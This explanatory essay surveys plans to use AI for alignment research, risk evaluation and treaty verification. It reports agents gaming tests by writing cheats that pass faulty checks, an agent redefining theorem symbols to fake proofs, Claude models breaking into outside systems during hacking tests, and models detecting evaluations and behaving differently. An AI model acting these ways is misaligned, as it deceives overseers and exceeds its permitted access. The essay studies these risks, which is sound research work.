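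Carlsmith sees three ways to deal with the risk that AIs doing alignment research are scheming. The first AIs capable enough to do the research may not be schemers, particularly if they work on limited tasks and don't need long-term goals of their own. If they would scheme by default, developers may be able to detect and prevent it. If that fails, developers could try to get good research out of scheming AIs by checking the work very thoroughly, finding ways to stop them from holding back, and blocking their other dangerous options.

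Carlsmith says that last route should scare people, and that a developer heading for it should first look for another plan, such as restraint. A developer that takes it anyway, he says, should aim to get enough research to rule out scheming in later models. He is more hopeful about getting experimental work this way than conceptual work, because developers would have to rely on checking the output, since a schemer can fake the evidence about its own reliability.

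In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. If AIs that could do research arrived soon, he expected developers to build them in much the same way, so they might not scheme either. Detecting scheming may have become harder since then, if Pachocki is right that models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable.

### Teams of AI researchers

A model that behaves well alone may misbehave in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade the agents to write code just to pass that test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the problem.

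OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' code. Cheating rose to 94 percent among agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, compared with 4 percent among those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, catching cheats did not prevent further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing such code in the shared record, where it was nearly always labeled as rejected. They may have learned a working method from the code. This suggests that a lab should remove bad work from the shared record, not only reject it.

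Warnings from honest agents helped more, especially early on. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 82 percent when it showed that the cheat had been accepted.

The results varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, so the rates may be quite different in alignment research. But research agents do share work, as those in the weak-to-strong experiment did, and if a flaw spread that way, the results of separate projects would not be independent evidence.

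Something similar happened on a task closer to research. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one theorem-proving agent found it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the theorem trivially true, and that fraudulent proofs then spread among the agents through a shared library.

### Is the plan impossible from the start?

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, reject the plan to use AI for alignment research in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI able to align a superintelligence would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". In their view, the AI would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment.

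The online supplement *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* explains why the book sets such a high bar. People who try to solve alignment directly tend to conclude that they need to understand intelligence much better, and scientists have made only a little progress on that in seventy years. An AI that could solve alignment would be smart enough to deceive people strategically.

Their second argument is that people can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps. A developer can keep sending an AI's plans back until nobody can find a flaw, but that may only produce a plan too complicated for anyone to find its flaws.

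*The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024), a collection of arguments about the race to build human-level AI, argues that plans to have AI solve alignment get the steps in the wrong order, because developers need to have aligned the AI before they can rely on its solution.

Carlsmith responds to the circularity objection by saying that, as Leike argued, an MVP is probably easier to align than a superintelligence. The approach would still be circular if building an MVP required a lot of conceptual research that only an MVP could do. Carlsmith doubts that it does, but he can't rule it out.

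He also doubts that any AI capable of serious science would be a schemer. Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). He thinks people need only an AI they can trust with research tasks that would take an expert a year, not one smarter than every genius. That AI could build a successor they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on. Clymer sees no strong reason why an AI that has learned to follow instructions on year-long projects would stop doing so on similar ones.

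A commenter replied that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and that it is much harder to check whether a change makes an AI more obedient than whether code works. Clymer answered that people only have to align the first AI in the chain, which doesn't need to do much more work than they can evaluate.

His answer weakens the claim that useful AI must be smarter than any human, but it holds only if people can evaluate a year of alignment research. Some of that research will involve fuzzy tasks, and the first AI's undetected mistakes could affect how it trains the second. Anthropic's experiments don't settle this, because Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that AI can reduce measurable failures and still deny that it can align a superintelligence.

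Their argument about judgment is harder to answer, since it holds even if the AI is honest. Carlsmith notes that people learned to build rockets and nuclear reactors mainly through knowledge they could test. He agrees that aligning superintelligence probably takes deep understanding, but says that by then the AIs could be the ones who have it. But people would have to know that those AIs were trustworthy, and for that they would rely on the kind of safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues expect to go wrong. Carlsmith also worries that disagreements about alignment could persist even after vastly more research, leaving some of the people in charge mistaken.

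If an MVP is out of reach, Carlsmith thinks automated research could still produce evidence of how hard alignment is, which would help justify restraint. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to fail to act on such evidence. They find it all too plausible that an AI would openly warn its developers that it will one day betray them, and that the developers would blame alarmist training data and train it to stop saying so.

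## What could AI labor do for risk evaluation and restraint?

Evidence that alignment is hard helps only if people believe it and can act on it together. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written for the think tank Forethought, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that AI could help with both. They consider a wider range of dangers than Carlsmith does, including engineered pandemics, but many of the tools they want would support his security factors.

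### Getting the protective tools first

Forethought sorts the tools into three groups. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, help people anticipate what will happen. Coordination tools help groups negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Risk-targeted tools each address one danger, and this group includes automated alignment research. So Forethought wants the other tools alongside automated alignment research.

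One of Forethought's 2026 design sketches describes reliability tracking, a tool that would show how well someone's past statements on a subject had held up. A reader of OpenAI's latest safety pledge could then see at once what happened to the computing power it promised the Superalignment team.

Companies will build many of these tools anyway once there is a market for them. Forethought argues for building them sooner because, when AI improves quickly, a few months can change which capability arrives first. Suppose AI becomes able to automate capabilities research in March and alignment research in June. Automating alignment research four months earlier, in February, would give safety research a one-month head start.

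People can speed up the development of a particular tool by collecting training data for it, building a benchmark that developers will compete on, or persuading a company to give it computing power. They can often do this without anyone's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous capability usually takes a consensus.

Forethought proposes that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) focus on such tools now, and thinks the share could easily pass half later. It gives no calculation for either figure. It also concedes that extra effort may speed up an obviously profitable tool by only a few weeks, so the argument is strongest for tools with few paying customers, such as those for verifying treaties.

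Coordination tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that they could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments are especially risky because someone could use them to make threats credible, or humanity could commit to a choice before it knows enough to choose well.

### Forecasting

Carlsmith expects most AI work on risk evaluation and restraint to be easier to check than alignment research. Forecasting fits this description best. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

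$\text{Brier score} = \dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its benchmark of questions about future events. Scores are adjusted for question difficulty. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records, scored 0.081, and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error.

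Most of these questions are about things like economic data and get an answer fairly soon. A forecaster that does well on them could help predict what the next model will score on a hacking test. But doing well on them is weak evidence that it can predict whether a model will turn against its developers two years from now, because there is no series of past AI takeovers to train it on.

### Searching for trouble

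AI already does some risk evaluation on a scale people couldn't match. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic learned that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search for such cases. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic then ran a simple scan for signs of internet access over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

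People can check this kind of work by reading a flagged transcript and seeing whether the model broke into something. Checking what the search missed is harder. Finding all four known incidents is a good sign, but a search that missed 30 percent of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$). Planting more known cases would give a better estimate of how many incidents the search misses.

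### The overall judgment

Finding incidents is only one part of deciding how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines many kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment is low. The argument depends partly on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claude contributed a review of the assessment.

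METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

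This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had extensive access to other non-public data for a second assessment, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

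The accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

So Carlsmith's expectation holds for forecasts and transcript searches, but not for the overall judgment of risk, which is a fuzzy task much like the safety assessments that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Extra AI labor would give evaluators more evidence to interpret, but they already disagree about what the existing evidence means.

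### Models that suspect a test

Safety tests are also becoming harder to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would otherwise, so a good result is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

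The model may have considered the possibility that it was being tested and carried on as usual, so the 96 percent figure doesn't measure how often its behavior changed. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. It used interpretability tools to look inside the model and counted the transcripts in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice. The share was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or by how much.

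AI labor could produce many versions of the same task, some with obvious signs of a test and some without. Evaluators could then compare the model's behavior across versions, though only if the model doesn't recognize the realistic ones as tests. Monitoring is another way to catch bad behavior, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties it relies on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

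### Proof instead of testing

If tests can mislead, developers might prefer a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a family of methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification says, also in mathematics, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right. Where certainty is out of reach, the proof can instead put a limit on the probability of a violation:

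$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{world model}) \le \varepsilon$

For an AI that controls a power grid, the world model would describe how electricity flows through the lines, and the specification might require that no line overheats. The verifier would have to show that the controller meets that requirement under all the conditions in the model. In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into a program called Safeguarded AI, led by David Dalrymple, to develop this approach.

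AI has since become very good at writing proofs. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, in October 2026. The checking program Lean had verified the proof. People who rely on such a proof don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, as long as they trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it does. This should make the verifier's job much easier.

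It does much less for the other two parts, the world model and the specification. In mathematics, the definitions fix what a theorem is about, but a power grid also has storms and faulty sensors, and a proof doesn't cover hazards that the world model leaves out. The specification can also be wrong. The DeepMind agent that redefined a theorem's symbols produced a valid proof of the wrong statement, and "don't harm people" is far harder to write in mathematics than a limit on a wire's temperature.

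AI could draft world models and specifications, but people would have to judge whether they are right, which is another fuzzy task for anything as complicated as human society. The method looks most useful for narrow systems with clear rules, such as the software on a chip that should run only with a valid signature. A treaty on AI might depend on chips like this.

### Two rivals who might both wait

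Carlsmith thinks the AI race can look more hopeless than it is when people describe it, as they often do, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his 2026 essay on restraint, he imagines two countries, yours and a rival, that could build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50 percent if you build it first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither of you rushes.

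What you should do depends on how much you value each outcome. As an illustration, let a future led by your country be worth 1, a future led by your rival 0.5, a shared future 0.75 and extinction 0. If both countries rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. Your expected results are then:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

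If your rival waits, you do better by waiting. If your rival rushes, you do better by rushing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help. If $q$ is the probability that your rival waits, you should wait when

$0.675q + 0.2(1-q) > 0.5q + 0.35(1-q)$

which means when $q$ is above about 46 percent.

AI labor could raise $q$ by helping to verify treaties, which would give you better reason to believe that your rival is waiting. It could also help negotiate terms that make the shared future more attractive. Forethought suggests that AI could explore a huge range of possible agreements and work with confidential information that neither side would show the other. If better terms raised the value of the shared future from 0.75 to 0.9, you would need to be only about 33 percent confident that your rival is waiting.

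Risk evaluation also matters, because a rival that thinks the risk is low enough would rush however much it trusted you. If it put the extinction risk from its own AI at 5 percent, for example, it would expect a value of 0.95 from rushing while you wait and at most 0.75 from waiting. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a rival might not want an agreement. Forethought hopes that AI forecasters with strong records could bring the two sides' expectations closer, but each side would have to accept the other's forecaster, or both would have to accept a third one.

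### Checking a treaty

A treaty on AI could start with computing power, since a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centers are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a fraction $f$ of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader after

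$t = 8\log_2(1/f)\ \text{months}$

This takes a little over two years with 10 percent of the computing power, and about four and a half with 1 percent. Progress would probably slow during a pause, though automated research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building world-ending AI. He is much less confident about pauses that last decades, partly because the surveillance needed to rule out every secret project would itself be frightening.

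A treaty that also allows safe development to continue has another difficulty. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that keeps its secrets, but an international regulator might employ people who secretly work for a rival government. If the United States showed the regulator how a new model worked, those people could pass the knowledge to a hidden Chinese project.

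Forethought suggests that AI could act as an arms inspector that doesn't leak what it sees. That would remove a real obstacle to inspections, the fear of leaks, but only if both sides trusted the inspector. The organizations best able to build one are likely to be in the countries it would inspect, and an inspector with a hidden loyalty would be worse than a human spy because it could see everything.

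Carlsmith calls widespread political will the first and most central bottleneck for restraint. In the example of the two rivals, AI could help if both governments would accept a treaty they could verify, but it could do much less if either government doesn't want one. Carlsmith is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where a government can already make companies obey the same rules.

### A halt or a limit

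MIRI wants to stop AI development before anyone relies on AI to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, well below common estimates for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would also require monitoring of all but small clusters of AI chips and restrict research into better algorithms.

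Carlsmith accepts that a pure halt may be worth having if the danger is extreme enough. But he doubts it could last for decades, so he wants a pause to leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research by AI. He also thinks a plan with no way to approve safer systems is less likely to win support. MIRI's plan still requires ways to verify the halt, with or without AI, but it doesn't require proof that a more capable model is safe, which developers and evaluators currently find hardest to judge.

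How long a pause should last depends on how quickly it reduces the risk. Carlsmith weighs that reduction against two harms that continue during a pause. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, in his simple model another year's delay would have to lower the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve that. But to know when to end the pause, governments would need far more precise risk estimates than METR could get from Anthropic's evidence.

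OpenAI has proposed something between racing and a halt. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. Pachocki proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words or word fragments $x_i$, it is

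$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$

If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10.

Four days later, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company at the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and instead make the model more capable through reinforcement learning, which Leike linked to cheating and lying in earlier models.
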